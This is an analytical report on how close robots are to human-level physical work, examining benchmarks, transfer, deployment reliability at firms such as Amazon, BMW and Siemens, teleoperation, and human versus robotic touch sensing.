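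RoboArena spreads the cost of testing among volunteers, who run two policies on the same task and judge which did better. The results feed an Elo rating like those in chess. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends such tournaments because they need fewer expensive trials. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams have already gamed them by volunteering to judge and then often failing to finish their assigned evaluations. A more basic limitation for this forecast is that Elo ratings only compare robots with each other, so the top-rated robot could still be far below human level.

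Simulated tests can be reset without manual work. Stanford HAI describes BEHAVIOR, a set of 1,000 household tasks that a Stanford team simulated in 50 virtual houses, gardens, restaurants and offices. The set is close to what the threshold requires because it is long and was drawn up by people who don't sell robots, but simulated cloth and liquids are less awkward to handle than real ones.

The choice of tasks can greatly change a robot's score. In April, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cited Stanford's AI Index for the finding that robots fail at 88% of household tasks. Robots from the company Figure failed half as often in September, but the difference may be due more to the choice of chores than to five months of progress.

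### Why transfer is so hard to establish

To show that a robot can do something new, a company has to know everything the robot has already learned. That was easy when a robot learned one task from a few hundred recordings, but it is much harder with a model trained on data from many robots, videos of people and a large part of the web.

People can reasonably disagree about whether cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer was a new task for π0.7. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) explains that the company had collected no demonstrations of this task. After a long search of the training data, the company found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in a home and some related recordings in a public dataset. These looked quite different from what the robot later did. So the robot was doing more than replaying a recording, but it did have related training data.

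The robot's success also depended heavily on its instructions. When told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, it did part of the job after a few false starts but never quite finished. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reported that it succeeded 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time when a person guided it. With coaching, the person does the planning, and the robot supplies only the movements. That is a real achievement in sensorimotor skill, since a robot that can follow the instruction "pull the basket out" on a machine it hardly knows has solved much of the physical problem. It would still fail the threshold, which doesn't allow remote help. (Physical Intelligence later used the coaching sessions to train a planner that gave the instructions itself, which improved the results considerably. But by then the robot had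 trained on the task.)

Another π0.7 test varied the robot instead of the task. The company had trained the model to fold T-shirts on a small two-armed robot, then tested it on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The Decoder reported an 80% success rate. This matched the first attempts at folding with those arms by skilled human operators, who had teleoperated robots for an average of 375 hours. The comparison is fair and the result is good, but the operators were working through clumsy grippers, and with their own hands they would hardly ever fail to fold a T-shirt.

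Rivière and Denain suspect that robots can adapt to a new kitchen more easily than to familiar objects in an unfamiliar state, such as a plate with dried food on it or a dishwasher with one free slot. Holson told Scientific American that even a different table, sock or type of lighting might cause the robots that won his medals to fail. He estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. If he is right, a robot that needs eight hours of recordings for one sock would need 80 hours for most socks and 800 for most socks in most bedrooms, unless what it learns from other tasks reduces the amount.

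Figure's September test is the cleanest measurement of transfer so far because it included a comparison. The company trained two versions of its model on the same recordings of the chores, but only one had first been trained on a large collection of human behaviour. In the unfamiliar homes, that version completed 56% of trials and the other completed 9%. The broader training clearly helped, but one test can't show whether adding more data would keep improving the results.

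In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The developers collect demonstrations of their own job, train the model on them, test it and use its failures to decide what to record next. One team spent only four days teaching a robot to smooth the edges of its own spare parts. But customers would need this service much less if robots could already do unfamiliar jobs well.

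### Is there a trend in folding?

Laundry is the best task for comparing years because so many companies have tried it.

| When | Robot and items | Success | Speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | Demonstrations in general | No comparable rate | No comparable figure | Typically worked in one specific setting, often with training data from the same room |
| 2025 | Figure humanoid, towels | No comparable rate | About a fifth of a person's | None shown |
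| By February 2026 | Physical Intelligence, mixed clothes | 95% on easy items, 75% on harder ones | A fifth to a twentieth of a person's | 50 new items in a new home |
| April 2026 | π0.7 on unfamiliar arms, T-shirts | 80% | No comparable figure | A robot with no folding data |
| September 2026 | Figure, towels and two other chores | 56% over all three | No comparable figure | 30 new homes |
| December 2026 | Gobano, towels | 99.5% (claimed) | 68% of a worker's | None shown |
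| December 2026 | Sunday's Memo, clothes | No comparable rate | No comparable figure | 20 new homes |

Robots' success rates at folding fell during 2026 and recovered in December because the companies were testing different tasks. A towel is easier to fold than a pair of jeans, and folding towels all day in one place is easier than folding them and also making the bed in a stranger's house. The success rates and speeds therefore don't show a trend and can't be extrapolated to 2033.

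The entries for transfer to new surroundings are more informative. Physical Intelligence wrote in April 2025 that its own π0 and similar models had been tested only in surroundings close to those they were trained in. By the end of 2026, two companies had taken their robots into 20 or more unfamiliar homes. Transfer is clearly improving, though nobody can say how fast.

Comparisons within one company are more reliable than comparisons between companies. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence wrote that copying human demonstrations readily gets a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard. It then had separate models practise laundry, espresso making and box folding until they were reliable. Five months later, a single model, π0.7, matched the success rates of those specialists and was sometimes faster. This is the kind of progress that general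 parity requires, though it would have to extend to many more than three jobs.

These results support a high probability of parity on selected skills by 2033, perhaps including towel folding well before then. The evidence for general parity is weaker. Robots scored 52% on tasks an outsider chose, after training on each one, and 56% on familiar chores in unfamiliar homes. They scored 5% on a single nearly new task without help. The threshold for general parity is 90% with all of these difficulties combined, so the tests don't justify moving far from a probability of one in five.

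Holson's own estimate has changed by more than that. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six, which would be about 2032 at the earliest.

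## How reliable are robots in daily work?

A robot that does well in a test can still fail too often for a job, because a job repeats similar steps hundreds of times. Suppose a robot unloads a dishwasher with fifty things in it and handles each one correctly with probability $p$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it empties the machine without a mistake is

$$P = p^{50}$$

If failures were independent, a robot that handled each item correctly 99% of the time would finish a 50-item load without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per item, that rises to about 95%. But failures tend to cluster, for instance when low sun dazzles the camera. A robot with the same average success rate would therefore finish more loads without a mistake than this calculation predicts, and do very badly on a few.

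An employer cares about how often somebody has to step in. A robot that does one task a minute does 480 in an eight-hour shift. If each failure needs a person, a 90% success rate means 48 interventions a shift, or one every ten minutes. At 99% there are about five a shift, and at 99.9% there is about one every two shifts. It is hard to distinguish 99% from 99.9% with a short test, because a robot with a 99% success rate will complete a hundred attempts without a failure more than a third of the time.

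### Noticing and repairing errors

These sums treat every error as final. A person who drops a fork picks it up again, and a robot that can do the same needs much less help. Suppose it succeeds with probability $p$, fails in a way it cannot notice or undo with probability $q$, and otherwise notices the failure and tries again. If later tries go as well as the first, its chance of eventually getting the step right is

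$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

If the robot with 99% success repairs nine out of ten of its failures, $q$ is 0.1%, the success rate per item rises to 99.9%, and the chance of emptying the dishwasher rises from 61% to 95%. Repairing nine out of ten failures improves the success rate as much as having a tenth as many failures, but the repairs take time.

The best public data on robots' reliability in daily work come from Vulcan, Amazon's warehouse arm with force sensors. Amazon stores goods in fabric compartments about a foot square, which hold up to ten items on average, and Vulcan has to push things aside to fit another one in. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025) analyses 100,000 attempts, all checked by human annotators. The robot put the item away properly in 85.86% of them. In another 9.31%, the item didn't go in, but the robot kept hold of it and sent it back for a later attempt.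 The remaining 4.83% were defects, in which something fell on the floor, was damaged or ended up hanging out of the shelf.

By the formula, about 94.7% of items eventually reach a shelf without a defect, so retries remove well over half of the apparent failures. The robot stowed 224 items an hour, which implies about 261 attempts. If the defect rate was typical, one robot produced about 100 defects in eight hours, including roughly 80 dropped items and five damaged ones. People drop things too, so not all of these defects count against the robot. But Hudson and colleagues write that expanding the system will take a disproportionate effort to reduce defects, while harmless failed attempts only take up time.

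### Warehouses and laundries

A second version of Vulcan, described in *Vulcan Pick* by Park, Kulick and colleagues, does the reverse job of taking a particular object out of a cluttered shelf. According to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 extractions in the first three months of 2025, or 90.9%. For about 19.4% of requests, the robot didn't attempt an extraction because it couldn't find a workable plan, and it passed the item to a person. If those were the only ways to fail, the robot completed about 73% of requests. Each failure also takes more time than a single pick, since the whole shelf may have to travel to a human worker.

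These figures don't support Epoch AI's rating of picking and placing as a task in production, though Amazon's robot, Vulcan, may have improved since early 2025. Rivière and Denain define the task as needing over 99% reliability, and cite Vulcan as a robot that does it and rarely calls for help. Their estimate of over 99%, possibly 99.9%, comes from interviews with roboticists about warehouse deployments in general.

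Stretch, a Boston Dynamics machine that unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, is a better example. It sells for an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, works in warehouses of the clothing company Gap and appears to be faster than a person. An employee has to move it into place, and then it works alone. If it moved 500 boxes an hour, a failure rate of 1% would mean 40 failures in eight hours and a rate of 0.1% would mean four, so the range the roboticists gave matters a good deal.

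Amazon is expanding carefully. It has more than a million robots, but Huxiu reports that only a few thousand are arms that pick things up. Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) reports that Vulcan runs in Spokane and Hamburg and that Amazon plans wider use only in 2027. But the company expects its fleet of arms to more than double in 2026. Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025 but had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update that month to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*.

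DYNA Robotics has a better record at a simpler job. In three months its system folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, and 99% passed a quality check. About 2,000 towels failed, or 22 a day, which a laundry can easily refold. But the pass rate covers only finished towels, not how often someone had to untangle a heap or restart a machine. At the pace of DYNA's 24-hour napkin run, one robot would have needed almost eight months of continuous work to fold 200,000 items, so either the system folds towels much faster than napkins or DYNA used several robots.

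### Car plants and other factories

Figure's work at BMW is the best-known factory job for a humanoid. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot had to place three metal parts on a welding fixture, to within 5 millimetres, in each 84-second cycle. Figure aimed for all three parts to be placed correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and for no interventions, but it has not published its results on either measure. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots Built 30,000 BMWs. Here's the ROI* lists the 99% target as a result.

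Loading 90,000 parts takes about 30,000 cycles, or 700 hours at the required 84 seconds each. The robots ran for about 1,250 hours, so they averaged about two and a half minutes a cycle, a little over half the required pace. They were not necessarily slow, since the line may have stopped or the hours may include testing. A ten-hour shift at full pace has about 430 cycles, so the 99% target allows four bad ones, but the robot must repair those itself to meet the target on interventions.

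BMW was satisfied enough with the earlier pilot to continue. BMW Group (2026) announced in June that the newer Figure 03 would start sorting loose parts from large containers into trolleys at the same plant, which is harder than taking parts from a rack. A second job from the same customer is better evidence of reliability than a first, but BMW gave no intervention or reliability figures for the pilot.

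*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually frank account from Siemens of a less successful attempt. The team adapted a Physical Intelligence model to one job at a factory in Erlangen. The robot had to take from a pile a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable, then tuck it into a box so that the lid would close. The team collected 2,535 training episodes, about ten hours of data, over roughly two weeks on site.

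The final success rate "did not meet expectations". Zhu and colleagues don't state it, but in two 30-bag trials, some kinds of failure made up 7.7% and 23% of all failures, which matches one and three out of 13. Thirteen failures in 30 would mean a success rate of about 57%. (Twenty-six failures would also fit these shares, but the team had required at least 70% success before moving on from each earlier round.) In most failures, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. A person would shake the bag first to settle the contents. The team had dropped this step because the movement was hard to demonstrate by teleoperation and the model has no memory to keep track of repeated shakes.

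CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claims the opposite result for a job that sounds just as awkward. It says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. How good that is depends heavily on whether the figure counts first attempts or finished connectors. If a pack needed ten connectors and the robot couldn't correct its mistakes, nearly one pack in ten would have a fault.

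Other humanoids also have jobs, but there is less detail about how they do them. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*, from a company that sells market research, credits Agility's Digit with moving more than 100,000 crates for the logistics firm GXO under a paid contract. Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026) cites estimates from the consultancy IDC that makers shipped almost 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, with 69% going to research, education, shows and government data centres. That leaves about 7,700 for everything else, up from roughly 3,000 in all of 2025, though robots that have reached factories may not yet be doing useful work.

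### What the companies leave out

| Robot and job | Scope | Reliability | Help from people | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan, stowing | One warehouse, over 500,000 items | 85.9% of attempts; 4.8% defects | One person feeds three robots | Amazon's engineers |
| Vulcan, picking | Three months, 5,157 extractions | 90.9% of extractions | 19.4% of requests passed on after planning fails | Apparently Amazon, through Huxiu |
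| Stretch, unloading boxes | Commercial use; no totals | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Someone moves it into place | Roboticists' estimates |
| DYNA, folding towels | Three months, over 200,000 towels | 99% accepted | No figure | DYNA |
| CATL, connectors | No duration or total | 99% | No figure | CATL |
| Figure 02, sheet metal | 10–11 months, over 90,000 parts | Target only | Target only | Figure and BMW |
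| Digit, moving crates | Over 100,000 crates; no duration | No figure | No figure | A market-research firm |

None of these deployments has a published average time between breakdowns. Figure says only that hardware failures were minimal and that the forearm failed most often.

A claim of zero errors is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. *Forrester predicts cautious surge in humanoid robots* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a report that a robot from the Chinese company AgiBot handled 30% of a warehouse's material transport with zero errors. After $n$ attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$, which is 1% for 300 trips and 10% for 30.

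Remote operators are the easiest thing to leave out, because nobody sees them. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten robot makers' videos for a statement about who was in control. Three, all from Figure, said the robot was autonomous, five said nothing, and none said a person was steering. The lack of a statement doesn't prove that there was a hidden operator, but a company with a very low intervention rate has a strong commercial reason to publish it, so most of the unpublished rates are probably unflattering.

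### NEO at home

1X openly includes help from remote staff in what it sells with NEO, its $20,000 home robot. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from November 2026, NEO is meant to work alone by default, but the first owners get a robot that can do only basic chores and is initially blocked from cooking. For anything the robot doesn't know, the owner books a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who sees through its cameras and moves it with a virtual reality headset. Early in 2026, BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* put NEO's limit at very simple actions such as opening a door, and suggested that any task longer than 30 seconds was probably too much.

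The main first-hand test of 1X's NEO is from October 2025, before customers had the robot. A Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with it at 1X's headquarters and saw it complete no tasks on its own, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. SMARTmania describes an early press test, probably the same one, in which NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold each garment, and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person was controlling all of these movements, so NEO's own policy didn't cause the slowness, but a policy that learned by copying such sessions might be just as slow.

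Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, said NEO would do most tasks on its own later in 2026, though not very well at first. SMARTmania's description suggests this hasn't happened, but robots in customers' homes may do more than the one the reporter saw.

A booked session also differs from the remote help Waymo's cars get, because one employee operates one robot for the whole job. If that employee costs $25 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 20 hours, or 40 minutes a day, and leave nothing for the robot. Sunday's Memo robots needed an operator for only 0.2% of their folding time, so Sunday has a much better chance of making remote help affordable. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but says that many unusual cases needed teleoperation.

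### Arranging the work around the robot

The most reliable robots work where engineers have removed the hard parts of the job. Before an item reaches Vulcan, a person takes it out of its crate, rejects it if it is damaged or contains liquid, and otherwise lays it on a conveyor in a stable position. Another machine turns it the right way round, and a separate hook holds back the elastic bands across the shelf. Vulcan grips with two small conveyor belts, so it never has to adjust an object between its fingers. At Siemens, Zhu and colleagues installed light panels, fixed the box and the bin in position, and printed special fingertips. Market Business News reports that BMW put up partitions and safety barriers for its humanoid pilot and improved the plant's 5G coverage.

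Reliability at a station set up for the robot is weak evidence of general parity, which requires robots to work in places nobody has prepared for them. Without the conveyor and the hook, Vulcan's 86% would probably be far lower. Setting up the station is still good engineering, and people arrange their own workplaces too.

Vulcan does generalize across objects. Its warehouse holds more than a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time, so engineers can't program the robot for each. A robot with the right tools can evidently handle a huge variety of objects if the task stays the same, but in a home the tasks and the room vary too.

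### Can a slow robot pay?

Rivière and Denain argue that speed is not the main obstacle to using robots, because a robot can make up for being slower by working longer hours. In March 2025, Amazon's Vulcan robot stowed 224 items an hour, while human workers on the same floor stowed 243. Over eight hours a worker would stow about 1,900 items, while a robot working for 20 hours, as Amazon intends, would stow almost 4,500.

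The argument is weaker for slower machines. Twenty hours is two and a half times an eight-hour shift, so it fully compensates only for a robot that works at 40% of a person's speed or better. Rivière and Denain say that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, which is too slow to replace one worker's daily output. Such a robot can still pay if it is cheap and rarely needs help. The cost of getting one human hour's worth of work from it is roughly

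$$C = \frac{r + \lambda m w}{s}$$

where $r$ is the robot's own cost per hour, $\lambda$ the number of interventions per hour, $m$ the length of each in hours, $w$ the helper's hourly pay and $s$ the robot's speed as a fraction of a person's.

A $130,000 humanoid that works 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, for three years costs about $7 an hour before repairs, power and interest. If it works at half human speed and needs no interventions, the work a person does in an hour costs about $14. With five interventions an hour, each taking three minutes of a $30-an-hour technician's time, that rises to about $29, which removes nearly all the saving over human labor. A robot that never needed help could work at a quarter of human speed and do the same work for about the same cost. This example is only illustrative, but it shows why a robot's intervention rate is more useful to a buyer than a video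 of it working fast.

The same sum can be done for Vulcan's labour. One person feeding three robots supports 672 items an hour, compared with 243 for a person stowing by hand. The three robots also produce about 38 defects an hour. If each takes a minute to put right, the system still handles about 410 items per hour of human work. At three minutes each the figure falls to about 230, and Amazon would need less labour without the robots. (It has another reason to use them, since they can fill the top shelves and spare workers the ladder.)

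Slowness matters less in a home. Most people would not mind if laundry took five times as long while they were out, as long as it was finished when they returned. But a robot that stops after ten minutes with a sleeve caught in its gripper has saved its owner very little, however quickly it was folding.

It is uncertain how soon robots will become more reliable. In a 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks offered a rule of thumb from his own career selling robots. After a laboratory demonstration, a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more years for each additional nine. Towel folding has so far taken longer than the rule's ten-year minimum. The Berkeley robot folded a towel in 2010, and about fifteen years later DYNA's machines succeeded about 99% of the time.

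If household chores follow the same course from the demonstrations of 2025, robots won't do them with 99.9% success before 2035. General parity could still come sooner because its threshold is only 90%, and these deployments give little reason to move its estimated probability far from one in five. But they make parity in paid work by 2033 look considerably less likely than that, because a robot that succeeds 90% of the time would still need help far too often.

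## Are robot hands and touch sensors good enough?

Robot hands can already do many household tasks when a person controls them remotely, so for those tasks the hands are not the main obstacle. There is much less evidence that robot hands can do tasks that people do mostly by feel, such as finding one key at the bottom of a bag.

### Human touch

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 nerve fibres for touch, according to *Tactile sensory coding in the glabrous skin of the human hand* (Johansson and Vallbo, 1983). To study these fibres, the physiologists Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo pushed a fine tungsten needle through the skin into a nerve of an awake volunteer, touched the hand and recorded the electrical impulses from one fibre at a time. They sampled 334 fibres this way in *Tactile sensibility in the human hand* (1979).

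Of these fibres, 56% are fast-adapting and fire only while the pressure on the skin is changing. The other 44% are slow-adapting and keep firing while the pressure stays constant. Within each group, type I fibres respond to a small patch of skin with a sharp border, and type II fibres respond to a wide area with a vague border.

| Type | Probable nerve ending | Area of skin | What it signals |
|---|---|---|---|
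| Fast-adapting I | Meissner corpuscle | Mostly 2–8 mm across | Changes in the skin's shape, slow vibration, the start of a slip |
| Slow-adapting I | Merkel cell complex | Mostly 2–8 mm across | Steady pressure, edges |
| Fast-adapting II | Pacinian corpuscle | Often a whole finger | Fast vibration, such as a held tool striking something |
| Slow-adapting II | Ruffini ending | Wide | Stretching of the skin and its direction, movement of the finger joints |

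Both kinds of type I fibre are concentrated in the fingertips. The fast-adapting ones are about 0.9 mm apart there and the slow-adapting ones about 1.3 mm, compared with 2.2 and 3.8 mm in the palm. Each fibre responds to a patch of skin, and these patches overlap heavily, so even a pinprick excites many fibres at once.

Some of the processing takes place in the skin. A slow-adapting type I fibre fires more strongly when the edge of an object crosses its patch of skin than when the object covers the whole patch, which sharpens the object's outline before any signal reaches the brain. Johansson and Vallbo found that fast-adapting type II fibres can fire in response to a movement of a thousandth of a millimetre at the vibration frequencies they are most sensitive to.

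Receptor counts can be confusing because nerve fibres and nerve endings are different things. *Cognizant and Socially Aware Robotics* (Liu, John and Dahiya, 2025) gives a figure of 100,000 to 400,000 touch receptors for the whole body. A single fast-adapting type I fibre has 12 to 17 points of high sensitivity, each probably with its own ending, so a hand has many more endings than its 17,000 fibres. A robot hand with 17,000 sensors would match the number of signals a human hand sends, but this alone would not give it human touch.

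### How a hand stops a slip

The full glass from the beginning shows what all this sensing is for. If two fingers hold a glass of mass $m$ from opposite sides, each must press with at least

$$F = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, a measure of how well skin holds on the surface. A 400 g glass needs about 3.9 newtons from each finger if $\mu$ is 0.5, and twice as much if water halves the friction. People normally press only 10–40% harder than the minimum. Someone who expected a dry glass would therefore grip a wet one too weakly, and it would start to slip.

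People begin to adjust their grip about 74 milliseconds after an object starts to slip. In free fall, the object would drop 2.7 cm in that time, so it helps a great deal to detect the slip before the whole fingertip is sliding.

Delhaye, Jarocka and colleagues (2021) found that nerve fibres in the human fingertip signal when an object is starting to slip (*High-resolution imaging of skin deformation shows that afferents from human fingertips signal slip onset*). They pressed a glass plate against a volunteer's fingertip with a force of 4 newtons and moved it sideways. A camera filmed the fingerprint ridges through the glass while a needle recorded from one nerve fibre.

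The fingertip's skin began to slip against the plate at the rim of the contact, and the slip spread inwards to the centre. As the edge of the slipping region crossed the patch of skin that a fast-adapting type I fibre senses, it squeezed the skin there and the fibre fired. Most of these fibres stopped firing once the whole fingertip was sliding. On a more slippery plate, the squeeze and the burst of impulses came earlier.

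The nerves can therefore carry a warning while the middle of the fingertip still holds. About half of the touch fibres in a fingertip are of this type, according to *Surface strain measurements of fingertip skin under shearing*. The experiment recorded only 22 fibres, and the volunteers kept their fingers still, so it shows that the signal exists but not how the brain uses it. But Delhaye and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who had lost feeling in their fingers gripped too hard and still often dropped things.

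The brain also uses touch to check its predictions. If someone lifts a 200 g object expecting it to weigh 800 g, it leaves the table sooner than expected, and the hand corrects the lift about a tenth of a second later. If the object is heavier than expected, the fingers don't feel the vibration of liftoff at the expected moment, so they slowly increase their force until they do.

### Artificial touch

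Engineers can give a robot touch in several ways. One is to put a small camera behind a soft, transparent pad with an opaque outer coating. When the pad presses on an object, the coating takes on the object's shape, and the camera photographs it from inside. Dots printed on the pad show whether it is stretching sideways.

Another method is to put magnetic particles in a rubber skin and measure how the magnetic field changes when the skin moves. Resistive skins use a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. Capacitive skins have two conducting layers with a soft layer between them, and pressing the layers together changes how much charge they hold. A wrist sensor is simpler and usually tougher. It measures tiny bends in a piece of metal between the arm and the hand to work out the total force and twist on the hand.

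| | Fine detail | Fast vibration | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human fingertip | About 1 mm between fibres | Several hundred cycles a second | Whole hand, densest at the tips | Slow nerves |
| Camera behind a pad | Much finer than 1 mm | Limited by the camera | One pad at a time | Bulk, wear |
| Magnetic skin | Depends on the spacing of the sensors | Good | Pads or patches | Nearby magnets and steel |
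| Resistive or capacitive skin | Depends on the spacing of the sensors | Often good | Large areas | Wiring, drifting readings |
| Wrist force sensor | None | Often good | Total force on the hand | Cannot locate a single contact well |

A camera with 640 by 480 pixels, pointed at a pad 20 mm by 15 mm, can resolve details of about 0.03 mm, which is thirty times finer than the spacing of nerve fibres in a fingertip. But a camera that takes 60 pictures a second can measure vibrations only up to 30 cycles a second, while the fast-adapting type II fibres respond best to vibrations between 100 and 300 cycles a second. Measuring the fastest of these would take more than 600 pictures a second. Engineers could use a faster camera or add a small vibration sensor to the finger.

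Covering large areas with touch sensors is a harder problem. Liu and colleagues write that engineers have fitted touch-sensitive skin to large parts of humanoids such as iCub and ASIMO, but even the most advanced humanoids have far fewer sensors than a person. They attribute this to the difficulty of making so many sensors work together while using little power and keeping delays short. They also expect the data to overload a robot's internal connections, and propose processing it close to the sensors, much as human skin does when it sharpens the edges of what a person feels.

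The amount of data from a hand looks manageable. If 17,000 sensors each sent a thousand two-byte readings a second, they would produce 34 megabytes a second, less than the 55 or so that an ordinary colour camera produces before compression. With 400,000 sensors over a whole body, the total would be 800 megabytes a second, and worrying about the amount of data would be more reasonable. In a hand, the bigger difficulty is probably running thousands of connections through moving fingers without any breaking.

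Delay doesn't have to be a problem either. The racing drone from Delft sent commands to its motors 500 times a second, although Liu and colleagues write that ordinary computers cause delays that can add up to minutes. If a sensor detects a slip early enough, electronics can react much faster than a human hand.

Skin has a large advantage in durability because it grows back. At the pace of Amazon's warehouse arm, a robot working 20 hours a day for 300 days would make about 1.6 million grips a year. Suppose a touch-sensitive pad cost $50 and lasted for 50,000 grips. It would need replacing about every ten days, at a cost of about $1,600 a year for each finger, plus downtime. The expense and downtime matter a good deal to an employer, but a developer trying to meet the threshold of 100 everyday tasks could fit new pads before the test.

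### Hands and motors

The standard robot hand, a gripper with two parallel fingers, has changed little in decades. In his September 2025 essay on dexterity, Brooks traces it to the mid-1960s. He used such grippers at Stanford in the 1970s, and the one his company sold in the 2010s was much the same, apart from a camera inside. One German supplier offers more than a thousand kinds of these grippers. The main alternative is the suction cup, and delivery companies have changed their packaging to suit it.

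Jointed fingers have a worse record. Brooks writes that nobody has made any that are robust, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial use. That may be slightly too harsh, since Figure 02 has jointed fingers and worked at BMW for about ten months. But its forearm failed more often than any other part, and one job with sheet metal is little evidence of how well the fingers would hold up in a kitchen.

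The basic difficulty is fitting strong motors into a small space. Small electric motors spin fast but turn weakly, so engineers add gears. A gear ratio of $N$ multiplies the motor's turning force by roughly $N$, but it also makes the motor harder to move from outside:

$$J_{\text{felt}} = N^2 J_{\text{motor}}$$

Here $J$ is the rotational inertia, or resistance to a change of spin. With a ratio of 100, the finger moves as if the motor's spinning part were 10,000 times heavier. If such a finger bumps into a wine glass, the glass may break before the finger gives way. With a ratio of 10, the factor is only 100 and the finger gives way easily, a property engineers call back-drivability. But the motor must be ten times as strong to grip equally hard, which makes it larger and heavier.

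A back-drivable finger can also sense some contact without touch sensors, because the current in its motor rises when the finger meets resistance. High-friction gears hide that signal. But Brooks insists that a hand also needs sensors in the material that touches the object.

Muscles avoid part of this trade-off because they are soft and springy. Liu and colleagues describe artificial muscles made of soft materials or shape-changing alloys, but write that there is still no way to control them efficiently, on very little power, and very fast when necessary. People also have their strongest finger muscles in the forearm, where they pull the fingers with tendons. Many robot hands copy this arrangement, which keeps the hand light but adds cables that can stretch and wear.

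Degrees of freedom, the independent ways a hand can move, are the closest thing to a record of modern robot hands' progress over time. The Atlas hand had seven and, by 2026, 13, compared with more than 20 in a human hand. Two hands from one company are too few to establish a trend, and more joints mean more parts that can break. Ryu and colleagues argue that dexterity depends less on the number of fingers than on which kinds of failure a hand can tolerate. A useful record would list each new model's grip force, weight, speed, price and number of grips before failure. Without that data, nobody can extrapolate progress in hands to 2033 the way people extrapolate computing power.

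### Remote control as a test of the hardware

A robot may fail at a task because of its hand or because of the policy that controls it. Having a skilled person operate the robot instead helps to identify which. If the person succeeds, the hand is good enough for that task, and a better policy could in principle succeed too.

By this test, current hardware can do quite a lot. An operator used the new Atlas hand to work a drill and change its bit. People steering 1X's NEO folded garments and fetched water, though slowly. Skilled operators who tried folding T-shirts with unfamiliar industrial arms succeeded about 80% of the time on their first attempts. Operators usually feel little or nothing through the robot, so their successes also show that human judgement and a camera view are enough for these tasks.

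A failure under teleoperation is harder to interpret because the controls may be to blame. Holson, quoted by Brooks, points out that there is no good standard way to relay forces at the robot's wrist to the operator. Operators also find it hard to see and control every finger. The Siemens team gave up on shaking the bag because the movement was hard to demonstrate by teleoperation, though an industrial arm can easily shake a bag. The headset and controllers may likewise account for most of the two minutes NEO takes per garment.

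What a robot hand can do under teleoperation is a lower limit on what it is capable of. Robots that only copy their operators will tend to share the operators' clumsiness, but a robot that practises on its own can do better.

Some failures clearly come from the hardware. No operator or policy could have hung up Holson's dress shirt, because the gripper was too wide for the sleeve. A slimmer gripper might work, so this is a much easier problem than giving the robot a human sense of touch.

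### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks thinks better grippers will not be enough. He argues that human dexterity depends on touch, and that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the raw signals into a suitable form. People have no comparable way of recording touch, storing it and playing it back. So he concludes that training humanoids on videos of human hands will not make them dexterous. The companies he criticizes include Figure, which planned to teach its robots from first-person video, and Tesla, whose workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while doing chores.

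His most vivid evidence for the importance of touch comes from two videos from Johansson's laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she takes about four times as long. She fails several times to take a match from the box, fails to pick up another that has fallen on the table, and fumbles with the one she finally gets.

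She lit the match, but too slowly to meet the threshold used here, which allows a robot at most twice as long as an ordinary adult. The test is too hard on a robot without touch in one way, because the woman had a lifetime of practice with feeling in her fingertips and none without it, and too easy in another, because she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. The evidence is also limited to one person lighting one match.

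A reader of the essay pointed to a better comparison, Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has had her whole life to adapt. Brooks agreed that she lives remarkably independently and works as a law clerk. But he said videos showed that her dexterity was very different from other people's, and well short of what factory work or nursing requires. He gave the example of reaching into a pocket inside a bag, recognising several objects without seeing them and pulling out the one he wants. Stenger's case suggests that people can do many everyday tasks without touch but not all of them, at least not at an ordinary speed.

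Robots can manage without touch on many tasks that seem to need it. Physical Intelligence's models work from camera images and joint positions, without touch sensors in the fingers. In September 2025, Brooks used Holson's challenges to illustrate what robots with humanlike hands could not do. By December, Physical Intelligence's robots had completed most of them with simple grippers. They succeeded only about half the time, so the result doesn't refute Brooks on dexterity in general.

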